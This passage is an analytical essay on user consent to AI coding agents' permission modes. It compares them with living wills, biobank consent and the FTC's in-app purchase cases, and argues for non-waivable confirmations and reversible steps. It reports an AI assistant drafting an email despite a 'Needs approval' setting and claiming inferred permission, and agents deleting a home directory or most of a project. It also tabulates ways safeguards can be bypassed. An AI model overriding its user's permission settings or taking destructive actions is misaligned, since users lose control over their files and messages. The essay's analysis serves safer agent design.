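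Later evidence is more favorable to living wills than Fagerlin and Schneider were. I.M. Matters' *Nearly one-third of older adults need end-of-life decisions made but lack ability* (2010) describes a study of 3,746 Americans aged 60 or over who died between 2000 and 2006. About 30% needed treatment decisions near the end of life but could no longer make them, and most of those with advance directives received the care they had specified. However, relatives or other proxies provided this information after the death, and some may have misremembered the patient's wishes as closer to the treatment given.

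Naming a decision-maker has problems too. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies that gave patients and their surrogates the same hypothetical medical situations and compared their answers. Surrogates agreed with patients 68% of the time, according to Pallimed's *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006). Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than those the law would have appointed by default.

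A reviewer model is a kind of surrogate, but its accuracy has to be tested directly rather than inferred from the 68%, because those surrogates faced hard questions about life and death, while most of an agent's actions are routine. The finding about chosen surrogates is more relevant. A patient who chooses someone to decide for her gives that person authority, but her choice doesn't make them any better at guessing what she wants. The same may be true when a user turns on a reviewer mode because she trusts the company behind it.

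Even a perfectly accurate prediction that someone would approve is not permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that algorithms will reliably predict which patients would be glad to have had a treatment they now refuse. Most people would still think doctors should respect the refusal. Doctors rely on what a patient would have wanted when they can't ask her, but the agent's owner is awake by eight in the morning and can be asked.

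### Binding one's later self

In a Ulysses contract, a person with bipolar disorder might, while well, instruct her doctors to treat her during a future manic episode even if she refuses at the time. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus (Ulysses to the Romans) has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore any later order to release him.

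Supporters of directives that bind a patient's future self say that she knows better what she wants when she is well. Following such a directive, however, would mean that doctors treat her while she is saying no. The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts that the directive can be autonomous but suggests that the right to revoke consent to a bodily intrusion may be impossible to waive. Whether the directive should override her refusal depends largely on whether she still has the capacity to decide when she refuses.

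A user who chooses a permissive mode can leave it whenever she likes, so her choice is not a Ulysses contract. It would become one if she told the agent, "Keep going tonight, even if I tell you to stop." An agent would rarely have good reason to obey that first instruction once she said stop, because stopping usually does little harm and she may have noticed something new since she gave it.

Binding oneself in the cautious direction makes more sense. A developer who knows she makes bad decisions when tired might decide in the morning that the agent may not deploy after six in the evening. If she can delete the rule immediately at midnight, it is only a reminder. A rule that takes a day to loosen would bind her, and would protect her from accepting an offer to switch modes when she is fed up with prompts. But the usual defence of a Ulysses contract is that the person will be incapable of deciding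 later, and this doesn't apply to someone who is merely tired. A delay is easier to justify than a flat refusal, and she would need a way round it if the site were down.

### Which modes meet the conditions

To meet the standard of broad consent, a permissive mode must have stated limits, independent review, notice of changes, and withdrawal that takes effect. The verdicts below use Claude Code's two modes as the main examples.

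| Condition | Bypass mode | Reviewer mode |
|---|---|---|
| Stated limits | Not met, unless the user sets them with a container | Mostly met |
| Independent review | Not met | Partly met |
| Notice of changes | Partly met | Partly met |
| Withdrawal that takes effect | Met for future actions only | Met for future actions, with some protection against losses that nobody can undo |

Bypass mode sets almost no limits of its own. Auto mode's published list of default blocks shows users roughly where its limits lie, but an ethics board would probably tell a biobank to shorten a list that long. OpenAI's Codex limits its sandbox to the project folder, which is easier to understand. But a clear limit isn't always safe, and this one leaves everything in the folder unprotected.

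**Independent review.** In a reviewer mode, a second model checks the agent's proposed actions one at a time, often within seconds. No ethics board examines research so closely, but the review is not independent, because Anthropic supplies both the agent and the classifier that checks it. An outside body that tested the classifier and published its mistakes would come closer to the institutional protection Steinberg describes in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, without having to review individual commands.

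*Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen* suggests that broad consent holds only while the biobank's administrative framework remains in place and new research leaves its overall aims and governance unchanged. The same test can apply to software updates. A vendor that improves its classifier but keeps the same blocks leaves the governance unchanged, much as a biobank does when it replaces a committee member. But Anthropic's exception for mods changed the governance, because it overrode users' own "always ask" rules. A line in a changelog is too little notice for that change, and Anthropic should have asked those users for consent again.

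An agent also changes when its user connects it to new tools. Jenkins and colleagues want researchers to work out when approving an agent once is enough and when it needs continuous checking, who may suspend or revoke the approval, and how oversight duties change after an update or a new connection. A user who accepted auto mode for a folder of code might reasonably expect the agent to ask again once it can also read her email.

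**Withdrawal.** Leaving either mode is easy, but it does not withdraw the user's other standing approvals. Switching to Manual even restores the broad allow-rules that auto mode suspends, as if withdrawing from a biobank revived a consent form the donor had signed years before. To withdraw properly, the user would need to see all her standing approvals in one place and cancel them together. Expiry dates would help with approvals she has forgotten.

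Withdrawal also has to reach work already under way. If the agent has started a long-running program or given a login token to another service, switching modes may not stop the program or revoke the token. A biobank has a similar problem when a donor withdraws after it has sent samples and data to laboratories in several countries.

A vendor can make some actions reversible, so that a user can withdraw consent after the agent has acted. If the agent kept deleted files in a holding folder for thirty days and delayed outgoing emails by ten minutes, a user who changed her mind in time could restore the files or stop the emails. A leaked customer list can't be recalled this way. Hofmann's proposal that an authorization should state the limits of withdrawal in advance suits irreversible actions like this, because a user who knows she can't take back a disclosure has a reason to exclude it from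 the start.

### Where the analogy fails

Review boards are more independent of researchers than a classifier is of its vendor. Many boards belong to the same university as the researchers, but US rules require at least one member from outside the institution and bar members with a conflicting interest from the review. The Norwegian diabetes study shows that a board can still miss a serious problem. An outside check on a reviewer mode would also make mistakes, but the company selling the agent would not be the only one looking for problems.

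Biobank donors usually risk much less than users of agents do. Giving a blood sample is nearly painless, and the main danger is that private information gets out. An agent can leak private information too, but it can also destroy the only copy of someone's work or take down the website she earns her living from. US law accepts broad consent for research on stored samples but not for new procedures on the donor's body, so it offers little support for extending the idea to an agent that can do serious damage. Users do benefit more directly than donors, however, because letting an agent work without asking saves them time, while most of the benefit of biobank research goes to society and donors carry the risk.

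In both cases, other people can bear the risk. A blood sample can reveal facts about the donor's relatives, who never signed a consent form. Good oversight may protect them, as it may protect the website's customers, but it doesn't mean they have consented.

Biobanks adopted broad consent largely because going back to donors was costly or impossible. The biggest difference with agents is that the user is usually easy to reach. She is often at the keyboard, and even overnight the agent can usually leave a deploy until morning. Asking her about every action would still tire her, so there is a good case for letting a reviewer handle the routine ones. That case is much weaker for the few actions she could never undo, since answering a question about one would take her only a few seconds.

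## The case for confirmations that no mode can switch off

A user can be right to switch off nearly all her prompts and still be better off keeping a few. On this view, some confirmations should be non-waivable, meaning that the agent stops and asks in every mode, including bypass mode, and no setting lets the user prevent it. The usual candidates are confirmations before the agent does something that nobody can undo, spends money, communicates on the user's behalf, or affects other people.

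### What a fresh question adds

When the website's owner started her session, nobody could have told her which folder the agent would delete. Just before the deletion, the agent has a command with the folder's name in it. A one-line question then can give her most of the information she lacked when she first consented, so it can get better consent than any notice at the start.

If a step is reversible, it hardly matters when the user withdraws her permission. She can find a badly renamed file later and rename it. But once the agent has destroyed the only copy of something, withdrawing permission achieves nothing, so her last chance to do so is just before the agent acts.

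Purchases are sometimes refundable, so the argument for confirming them depends less on irreversibility. People agree to pay a particular price for a particular thing, and an approval that mentions neither omits what a buyer would ask about first. Messages need confirmation because the recipient takes them as the user's word. If an agent sends a client a mistaken email, the user can send a correction, but the client will already have read the first email.

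When an action affects other people, the owner's "yes" still cannot replace their consent. Asking her to confirm only gives her a chance to notice that she is about to, for example, publish their addresses. If she has no right to authorize an action at all, the agent should refuse rather than ask.

A command does not always do what the user asked, so a second confirmation can be useful even when she has already named the folder she wants to delete, though it is often redundant. Zhong and colleagues collected a report of an agent that tried to delete a file named `~`. In a command, that character normally stands for the user's home directory, and the agent had not marked it as an ordinary file name, so it deleted the home directory. The plan was harmless, so only a check on the command itself could have caught the mistake.

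### Purchases

The closest precedent for an agent that spends its user's money is a child spending a parent's money on a tablet. In January 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, announced a settlement with Apple over in-game purchases by children, some of whom had spent thousands of dollars. The FTC alleged that Apple had not told parents that entering their password to approve one purchase also opened a 15-minute window in which a child could make unlimited further charges.

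Apple had revised the process in September 2013 to put the password prompt before the "buy" button. Ad Law Access' *Apple to Pay at Least $32.5 Million in Refunds* (2014) notes the FTC's objection that the window remained and neither prompt explained that a charge would follow.

Under the settlement, Apple had to refund at least $32.5 million and obtain express, informed consent before charging anyone. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces $32.5M Settlement with Apple Inc*, Apple had to tell the customer what a specific charge was for, the exact amount, and which account would be billed. It could keep the 15-minute window if it disclosed the scope of possible later charges and the customer expressly agreed to them. The FTC therefore accepted standing approval, as long as customers knew they were giving it.

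The FTC sued Amazon over similar charges in July 2014, and the case went to judgment. Davis & Gilbert (2017) describe how Amazon's password rules developed. From March 2012, Amazon asked for a password only for charges of $20 or more. Under such a rule, a child could spend $950 on fifty $19 purchases without a prompt. From February 2013, according to Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases*, a second purchase within five minutes also triggered the prompt, but entering the password often authorized purchases for the next hour. Amazon later required a password for all first-time in-app purchases on its Kindle Fire tablets, but its oldest devices, which could no longer receive updates, still allowed charges of $1 or less without one.

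In April 2016 a federal court in Washington State ruled that it was an unfair practice to bill account holders for their children's purchases without express informed consent, as Proskauer's *FTC Prevails in Action Against Amazon for Unlawfully Billing Parents* (2016) reports. The U.S. District Court's order (2016) found Amazon liable but refused the FTC's request for an injunction and left the remedy for further argument. The appeal ended in 2017.

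Amazon's defence resembles the case for permissive modes. The legal test for unfairness depends partly on whether a practice's benefits outweigh its harm, and Amazon argued that customers prefer a seamless experience. According to the FTC, the court answered that a company can offer a streamlined experience and still obtain informed consent.

The cases apply imperfectly to agents, because the parents had not asked their children to buy anything, whereas someone who tells an agent to book a flight wants it to spend money. The cases are more useful for purchases the user did not ask for. Suppose the agent publishing the website finds that the hosting plan is full and buys a larger one for $40 a month. The owner may have entered her card details for the original plan, but she has not agreed to the new charge, just as a parent who typed a password for one game item had not agreed to other purchases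 over the next fifteen minutes.

Apple's three disclosures can also serve as a template for other confirmations. The first column below comes from the settlement, and the other two extend it.

| In-app charge | Deletion | Outgoing message |
|---|---|---|
| The activity behind the charge | The files, and whether another copy exists | The text and any attachments |
| The exact amount | The number of files | The number of recipients |
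| The account that will pay | Whose files they are | Who will receive it, and in whose name |

Current products leave much of this to settings. In Claude Code, the developer of a payment tool can mark it as requiring user interaction. No mode then approves it automatically, according to Anthropic's current documentation, which covers version 2.1.283 and later. A user can get the same protection by writing her own "ask" rule for the tool. In Codex, a tool's labels or its configured approval mode can also trigger an approval request, but in reviewer mode this request goes to a second model instead of the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, an undated documentation page.

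For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in late May and early June of that year. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions and no chance to approve or deny actions. Users therefore had no setting that would make the agent ask before buying something. The tests used email and files, though, so they don't show how the agent behaved at a checkout.

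### Consent when the buyer is away

A confirmation is of little use if the buyer is asleep. One alternative is to record her consent beforehand, precisely enough that others can check a purchase against it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, does this with signed mandates. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes them in *The Next AI Frontier*.

The user first signs an Intent Mandate, which records her instructions to the agent and can set limits such as a maximum price, a preferred merchant, or a requirement that the purchase be refundable. When the agent finds something to buy, a Cart Mandate records the specific purchase. Either the user approves the purchase herself, or the agent completes it within the limits she set. Both mandates carry a cryptographic signature, a code that depends on a secret key and no longer matches if anyone changes the text.

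Before going to bed, the website's owner might sign a mandate for the agent to renew her domain name with her current supplier for up to $30. If the agent finds the renewal at $24, it can pay, and the two records show that the purchase fell within her instruction. If the price has risen to $45, the agent needs her approval.

This is advance consent similar to Apple's permitted window, with the scope stated and agreed before any charge. It also fits the view that the scope of consent depends on evidence, because the buyer and the merchant can both point to the same record.

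A mandate proves what the buyer signed, which may differ from what she wanted. Davis Wright Tremaine's example of a shopping instruction includes "that fancy carry-on bag I was looking at the other day". If the mandate recorded only the price and the shop, the wrong bag could satisfy it. The firm presents the protocol largely as a way for merchants to prove that a payment was authorized, so a loosely worded mandate could become evidence against the buyer. If she cares which bag she gets, she should leave the final approval until the morning.

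### Outgoing messages

Of the agents Michael and Roesner tested, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode came closest to having a confirmation that users couldn't waive. It asked for explicit approval of every action that had a permission setting, including sending an email, and they found no way to turn this off or approve anything in advance. But ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail without asking, so a user tired of approving messages in chat could avoid the prompts by changing modes.

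The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each kind of action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected for drafts, and the browser's log showed that the request was labelled as not requiring approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from what they had asked it to do. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

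An unsent draft does little harm, and a person who asks for a draft probably wants one. But the user had already said how she wanted to give permission, and no setting let her insist on being asked without blocking drafts altogether.

Even in reviewer mode, Codex still asks the user to approve each desktop application the agent operates, according to OpenAI. She can therefore keep the agent out of her mail program entirely. But if she approves the program, she gives standing approval for whatever the agent does inside it, and the approval request does not show her the email.

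When Claude Code works through Claude in Chrome, auto mode relies instead on a rule that, as of September 2026, blocks sending page data to other sites by default. How well the extension's own safeguards work is less clear, because the attack tests Anthropic published in August used a substitute browser connection and left those safeguards out.

Anthropic has gone further for leaks of code and secrets. In August it described "hard denies", actions that the classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants to send her code to an outside service has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Running it by hand is very deliberate consent, because she has to type what she is authorizing. Leaving auto mode is worse, because a user who switches to bypass mode for one upload also removes the classifier from everything that follows.

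Codex's override is narrower. The user can pick one denied action from a list and approve it for a single retry, which the reviewer model checks again. The reviewer receives her approval but can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. If a vendor lets users override a block, this is the better design because it lifts the block for one action and leaves the others in place.

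### Deletions

Claude Code has a list of actions that no mode approves automatically. It includes recognized `rm` and `rmdir` commands, which delete files and folders, when they target what Anthropic calls critical paths. No allow-rule can approve these commands in advance. However, users can now turn off the prompt for dangerous `rm` commands in bypass mode, where the confirmation matters most.

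Many of the other entries on the list depend on a choice somebody has already made. They include tools covered by the user's own "ask" rule, tools her organization has set to ask, and reads or writes outside the project folder if she has turned on a setting that restricts them. These confirmations hold the user to her own earlier decision, as a Ulysses contract does, although she can still change the rule.

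A check on command names can also easily miss the action it is meant to stop. Zhong and colleagues point out that a filter for deletion would have to catch `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and countless alternatives. An agent could get past the filter unintentionally by writing a short Python script.

When Michael and Roesner tested Cowork, it asked before deleting files in a folder. Once the user said yes, she could not revoke the permission during that session, and it still applied if she returned to the session later. Confirming the first deletion therefore approved the rest as well.

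*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule for coding agents that build and run large scientific computations on shared machines. Submitting a computation always requires the user's approval, even if she has turned off confirmation for routine commands. So does writing to files outside her project and data folders, partly because an agent that could edit its own configuration might change its permissions. The developers have not moved any class of action to unattended running, and before they do, they want evidence that the action succeeds without human correction.

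| Confirmation or block | As of | How a user could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: deletions on critical paths | Documentation for version 2.1.283 and later | Turn the prompt off in bypass mode |
| Claude Code: hard denies | August 2026 | Leave auto mode, or run the command by hand |
| ChatGPT chat mode: all actions with a permission setting | May–June 2026 | No setting found, but agent mode did not ask |
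| Cowork: deletions in a folder | May–June 2026 | Approve once for the session |
| Codex: use of a desktop application | Undated documentation | Not by turning on reviewer mode |
| Pegasus AI Studio: submitting a computation | 2026 | Not by turning off routine confirmations |

### Is a compulsory question paternalistic?

A developer runs an agent overnight in a sealed container that holds only copies of her files. She has considered the risk and wants no questions. If the agent still stops at 11 p.m. to ask whether it may delete a folder, the vendor has overruled a competent adult about her own property, and she loses the night's work.

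The vendor overrules her decision not to be asked when it makes the question compulsory. Defenders of compulsory questions can soften this objection, though not answer it, by replying that she hasn't decided anything about the folder yet, so the vendor hasn't overruled her about it.

A better reply applies when the loss would fall on other people. Stopping someone from harming others isn't paternalism, and a user's sovereignty over herself, in Mill's sense, doesn't extend to her customers' addresses. The same reasoning supports Pegasus AI Studio's rule, because a careless submission takes up machines that other scientists are waiting to use. Consumer law also contains rights that buyers cannot sign away.

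If only the user stands to lose, defenders of these confirmations have to argue that they are rare and cost little. In the earlier calculation, a user answers 120 prompts a day and values her time at $60 an hour. If two of those prompts concern steps she can't undo, and she spends a minute on each, they cost her $2 a day. The freelancer with nightly backups, who faced an average loss of $3 a day without prompts, was better off switching off all 120 than answering them all. She does better still by keeping only these two, provided they catch every serious loss that the full set would have caught. If they catch only half, they save her $1.50 a day, which is less than they cost, and she is better off without them too.

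The hobbyist working in a container would lose only 20 cents a day on average, so even two prompts aren't worth the interruption. The objection holds for her, and Anthropic's option to turn off the deletion prompt is reasonable, since Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated machines. But the same setting is available on a laptop with client files, where it is harder to defend.

Commissioner Wright raised a similar objection when he dissented from the FTC's 3-1 vote to approve its settlement with Apple. According to *Apple to Pay at Least $32.5 Million in Refunds*, he dissented because the billing practices had affected a "miniscule percentage" of Apple's customers. His point has some force, since everyone has to answer a prompt that protects only a few. But those few had not agreed to the charges, even if most customers were content. The settlement also let Apple keep a convenient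 window for everyone who knowingly accepted it.

The burden that confirmations place on users also limits how many a vendor can make compulsory. Each new one makes the others less useful by drawing attention away from them, and people look for ways around a protection that gets in their way. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of Cursor, another coding agent, who disabled its delete protection so it could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

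A defensible list of mandatory confirmations would therefore be short. The agent would have to ask before disclosing other people's data or sending outsiders a message in the user's name, unless she had already approved that text for that recipient. It would also have to ask before destroying anything that has no other copy, except on an isolated machine. Purchases are a closer case because the money is hers, and a spending limit she has set may protect her as well as a confirmation would.

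### Making the step reversible instead

If irreversibility is the main reason for asking, a vendor can sometimes remove the reason by making the step reversible.

Spending caps keep a loss bearable but don't reverse it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to let an agent buy a flight. The user can give the agent her card number and tell it to stay within a budget, but then the limit depends on the model following instructions and resisting attack. Or a booking service can hold the card and enforce the limit itself, which is much safer because the agent cannot exceed the cap even if it makes a mistake. The cap should apply to the total, since a limit on each charge allows any number of small ones, as Amazon's $20 threshold shows.

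Delayed sending works only if someone looks before the delay runs out. Ten minutes is enough for a user at her keyboard to notice a wrong attachment, but it doesn't help a user who is asleep. For overnight work, the agent can save its messages as drafts for her to send in the morning. This protects her as well as a prompt would and doesn't interrupt the rest of the job. It fails only for messages that can't wait, which she could authorize in advance by recipient and subject.

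Recoverable deletion is the easiest of these to recommend, because keeping deleted files for a month usually costs little. But a holding folder protects only the files moved into it, and an agent can also destroy a file by overwriting it. In the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, overwriting files was slightly more common than deleting them.

Their own proposal, a filesystem called YoloFS, covers both. The agent works on what looks like the ordinary disk, but YoloFS holds every change in a separate staging area and leaves the original files unchanged. After each command it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end the user reviews the changes and either discards them or makes them permanent by committing them, which the agent cannot do itself.

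Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as one that checks code for errors, secretly destroyed files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three it accepted the changes as normal, but the user could still restore the original files. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about as often either way.

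These results are encouraging, but the test was narrow. The projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easy to notice, and the researchers planted the damage themselves. A program answered the permission requests in place of users, so the test could not measure how carefully people review changes before committing them.

That last gap matters because YoloFS still asks the user for consent. It replaces many questions during the work with one at the end that no agent can answer for her. By then she has better information, since she sees what happened to her files instead of a command whose effects she would have to predict. But the list of changes can be longer than anyone would read. In a separate speed test, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files. A useful review would have to group the routine changes and put the few alarming ones, such as a deleted source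 folder, first.

Staging also works only for changes on disk. It cannot recall an email or a payment, and it cannot make an agent forget a password it has read. To address that last problem, YoloFS asks the user beforehand. If a program that the agent runs tries to open her private login key, YoloFS pauses the program and shows her its name and the file's name. She can refuse once or set a rule for the future. Claude Code has an optional setting with a similar purpose, which prompts the user before recognized commands read files outside the project, even in bypass mode.

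If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses the access and lets the agent continue. Claude Code's sixty-second timer in July did the opposite for questions about direction, treating silence as permission to continue. For an irreversible step, refusal is the better default. The overnight job may finish with one task missing, but the user can approve it when she wakes up.

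## Whether people understand a one-time warning or a default setting

The first time the website's owner started Claude Code in auto mode, it showed her a notice with a link to the documentation. Whether that gave her a fair opportunity to understand depends partly on how people respond to such notices. Researchers have studied this for years with software licences, phone permissions, browser warnings and cookie banners. Hardly anyone reads long terms, but some short warnings stop most of the people who see them.

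### Terms and dialogs that people accept unread

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part. Bakos and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding the terms, since finding them took little effort.

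This is a problem for anyone who relies on the link in the auto mode notice. A link makes information available on demand, which is most of what O'Neill asks for, but it may inform almost nobody. Still, users have more reason to be curious about an approval mode than about a software licence, because the mode affects what happens to their files within minutes, while a licence rarely has any immediate effect.

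People also accept terms they would probably reject if they read them. For *The biggest lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 university students sign up for NameDrop, a social network they had invented. The sign-up page used clickwrap, which means that people accept the terms by clicking a button or ticking a box. About 74% took a shortcut that skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. The terms of service let NameDrop share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. About 98% of the students missed these clauses.

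The experiment shows that clicking "agree" is very poor evidence that someone has noticed a particular risk. A defender of consent can still argue that people agree to the terms a reasonable person would expect. Those terms wouldn't include the students giving up their children, but a user of bypass mode can expect some accidents.

A warning about an approval mode is only a few lines long, but people may still not read all of it. In *Trained to accept?*, a field experiment on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied the wording and buttons of a short dialog. Users accepted more often the more the dialog resembled a licence agreement. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the user's freedom to choose made acceptance less likely. More than half of the users answered within eight seconds, too quickly to have read the whole text. They had installed the software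 to protect their privacy, so one would expect them to be more careful than most.

### Permission before and during use

Approval modes more closely resemble the permission screens on early Android phones. Before installing an app, users saw a list of what it could access, such as their contacts or location, and had to accept the whole list or do without the app.

For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and 42% of laboratory participants did not know that the permissions existed. A minority did read the list and understood it reasonably well, and some said they had abandoned an installation because of it. The permissions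 screen was therefore of some use, but an app's developer could not tell whether a user who pressed "install" had read or understood it.

*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera et al., 2015) bears more directly on the scope of consent. The researchers lent phones to 36 people, recorded when apps used their permissions, and later asked the participants whether they would have blocked particular requests. About 80% would have blocked at least one, and overall they wanted to block roughly a third, although the apps already had permission for all of them. The share they would block in practice is probably lower, because the questions were hypothetical and saying no in an interview has no consequences. Still, the gap between what the apps were permitted to do and what participants wanted is what one would expect if people agree to a general description without picturing the occasions it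 covers.

The mode a user selects for a coding agent is even less specific than an Android permission, which at least named the contacts or the camera. One of Microsoft's products, for example, has a setting called "Allow all", which doesn't name anything in particular that the user is allowing.

### Warnings that stopped people

However, *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) showed that warnings can be useful. It analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in May and June 2013, each of which interrupted someone who was about to open a dangerous or suspicious page.

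| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a page that imitates a real one to steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| A problem with the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at five of the six warnings. The gap between the browsers on certificate warnings also suggests that design matters, though some of it has other causes. For example, Firefox remembered an exception permanently by default, so its users saw the same harmless warning less often.

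In a later experiment, *Experimenting at Scale with Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), Felt and colleagues showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning, which closed between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers. They then rewrote Chrome's warning in plainer language, gave the safe choice a prominent button, and made the risky one harder to find. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), they report that nearly 30% more of all users stayed away from the suspicious site, but admit that they failed in their other goal of getting people to understand the warning.

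The 2015 result is more useful to a vendor that only wants fewer accidents than to one that wants consent. A redesigned dialog could keep most people out of bypass mode while those who went ahead knew no more about the risk than before, so a vendor can't treat a change in behaviour as evidence of understanding.

People who ignore a warning aren't always careless either. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Reeder et al., 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had met a real warning. No single failing, such as habit, explained why people went ahead; their reasons depended on the situation, and some knew the site and trusted it. A developer who dismisses the bypass warning inside a container with no network connection may likewise be right to do so.

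Browser warnings have two advantages over a warning about an approval mode. They appear when the software has detected a particular problem, and they interrupt people who were trying to do something else. People see the bypass warning just after asking for the mode, before the agent has done anything. Presumably almost all of them will accept, so a high acceptance rate would be little evidence of how well the warning works. The users also differ, since people who use coding agents are mostly technical. Akhawe and Felt found higher click-through rates for several of the browser warnings among Linux users, who tend to be more technical.

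### How the design steers the answer

Cookie banners ask for consent directly, and European law regulates in detail how websites must ask. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) ran experiments on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. The banner's position affected how many people responded, and highlighting or preselecting an option strongly affected what they chose. Utz and colleagues concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies if every kind of tracking were off by default.

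For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) collected 680 consent banners from popular British sites and judged that only 11.8% met minimal requirements they drew from European law. They then showed 40 people different designs. Removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the banner blocked the page made no difference. The sample was small, but design details also affected people's answers in the larger German experiments.

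Designers call an interface that pushes people towards choices they would not otherwise make a dark pattern. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered American adults a dubious identity-protection service. About 11% accepted when the choice was presented neutrally. Mild dark patterns, such as a button marked "recommended" with no plain way to refuse, raised this to about 26%. Aggressive ones, which made people click through several more screens to say no, raised it to about 42%. The aggressive versions annoyed people, but the mild ones drew little backlash. Changing the price made hardly any difference.

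Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more susceptible to mild dark patterns. But Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and online consumer vulnerability*, found susceptibility in every group they studied and only weak evidence that income, education or age made much difference. On that evidence, one shouldn't assume that a developer's expertise protects her from a badly designed choice.

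This doesn't make Claude Code's prompts dark patterns, since refusing a change of mode is easy. But when one option both approves a plan and changes the mode, its wording may affect whether the user notices the mode change. In sessions that a user starts with bypass mode available, the option reads "Yes, and switch to BYPASS PERMISSIONS (no further prompts) for this session", and the capitals are hard to miss. In ordinary sessions it reads "Yes, and use auto mode", which makes the mode change look much more like a detail.

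More people would probably choose a permissive mode on their own than the cookie experiments suggest, because an agent that doesn't stop for approval saves a programmer hours, while a website visitor gains almost nothing from being tracked. Many experienced users of Claude Code turned off the prompts while per-action approval was still the default. As with cookies, though, the same person may answer differently depending on how the question is designed, which would make the answer weaker evidence of what they want.

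### What agent warnings tell the user

The first time someone starts an interactive terminal session in bypass mode, Claude Code shows a dialog for her to accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks. Claude Code closes if she declines. If she accepts, it saves her answer and, according to Anthropic's September documentation, does not show the dialog again. The dialog doesn't appear when a script runs the agent non-interactively, but Claude Code won't start a background session in this mode until she has accepted the dialog once.

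This warning is much like the licence agreements that Böhme and Köpsell's users had learned to click past, because users must accept it or do without. It also combines two different requests. One is to accept responsibility for any loss, which a person can do without learning what the loss might be. In 2025 the text warned of potentially dangerous commands and recommended a container that the user could easily restore after damage. The word "damage" suggests the right kind of loss, but the text did not mention deleted files or leaked data.

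VibeCodeHQ's *Claude Code Desktop Gets YOLO Mode* quotes a different dialog, which appeared in the desktop app in February 2026. It told users that "Claude will take actions without asking for approval" and that the mode was only for "trusted environments", but it didn't say what they could lose. "Trusted" is also a poor substitute for "isolated", the word in Anthropic's documentation. Most people trust their own laptop, but Anthropic advises against using bypass mode on a laptop with years of files on it.

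One advantage of this version was that the mode lasted for a single session, so the user had to turn it on again the next time. But users may object to repeated warnings. SynapseAI's *–dangerously-skip-permissions flag should bypass the permissions mode dialog without requiring persisted setting* reposts a GitHub complaint that the terminal warning came back at every launch unless the user added a line to a settings file. The suggested fix was to add the line and keep it with the user's other saved settings. Anyone who later copied those settings to another machine might never see the warning there.

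Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, shows a warning the first time a user selects a permissive approval level. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, as it stood in November 2026, describes this warning dialog for "Allow all", for an agent mode called "Autopilot", and for "Assisted permissions", in which a model judges each action. The documentation warns that the first two skip confirmation for "potentially destructive actions", including file edits and terminal commands. It advises using them only if the user trusts the workspace and understands the security implications, but nothing in the process tests that understanding.

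An earlier version asked the user to confirm once per session, the first time the agent tried to run a command. In *Getting YOLO mode in GitHub Copilot with VS Code* (2025), a programmer explains how to find the setting, after a narrower rule had failed to stop the prompts. "You say yes", the programmer writes, and the agent runs the rest of its commands without asking again. This is one person's blog, written to help others find the setting, but the programmer clearly treats the dialog as a step to get through.

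Other vendors are more direct about what can go wrong. *Auto-Approving Actions*, from the documentation for Kilo Code, another coding agent, warns of "data loss, file corruption, or worse". Snowflake's *Permission modes*, about the data company's CoCo agent, says, "The agent can still make destructive changes; you just won’t be asked first." The table compares these warnings.

| Warning | Where it appears | How often | Loss it names |
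|---|---|---|---|
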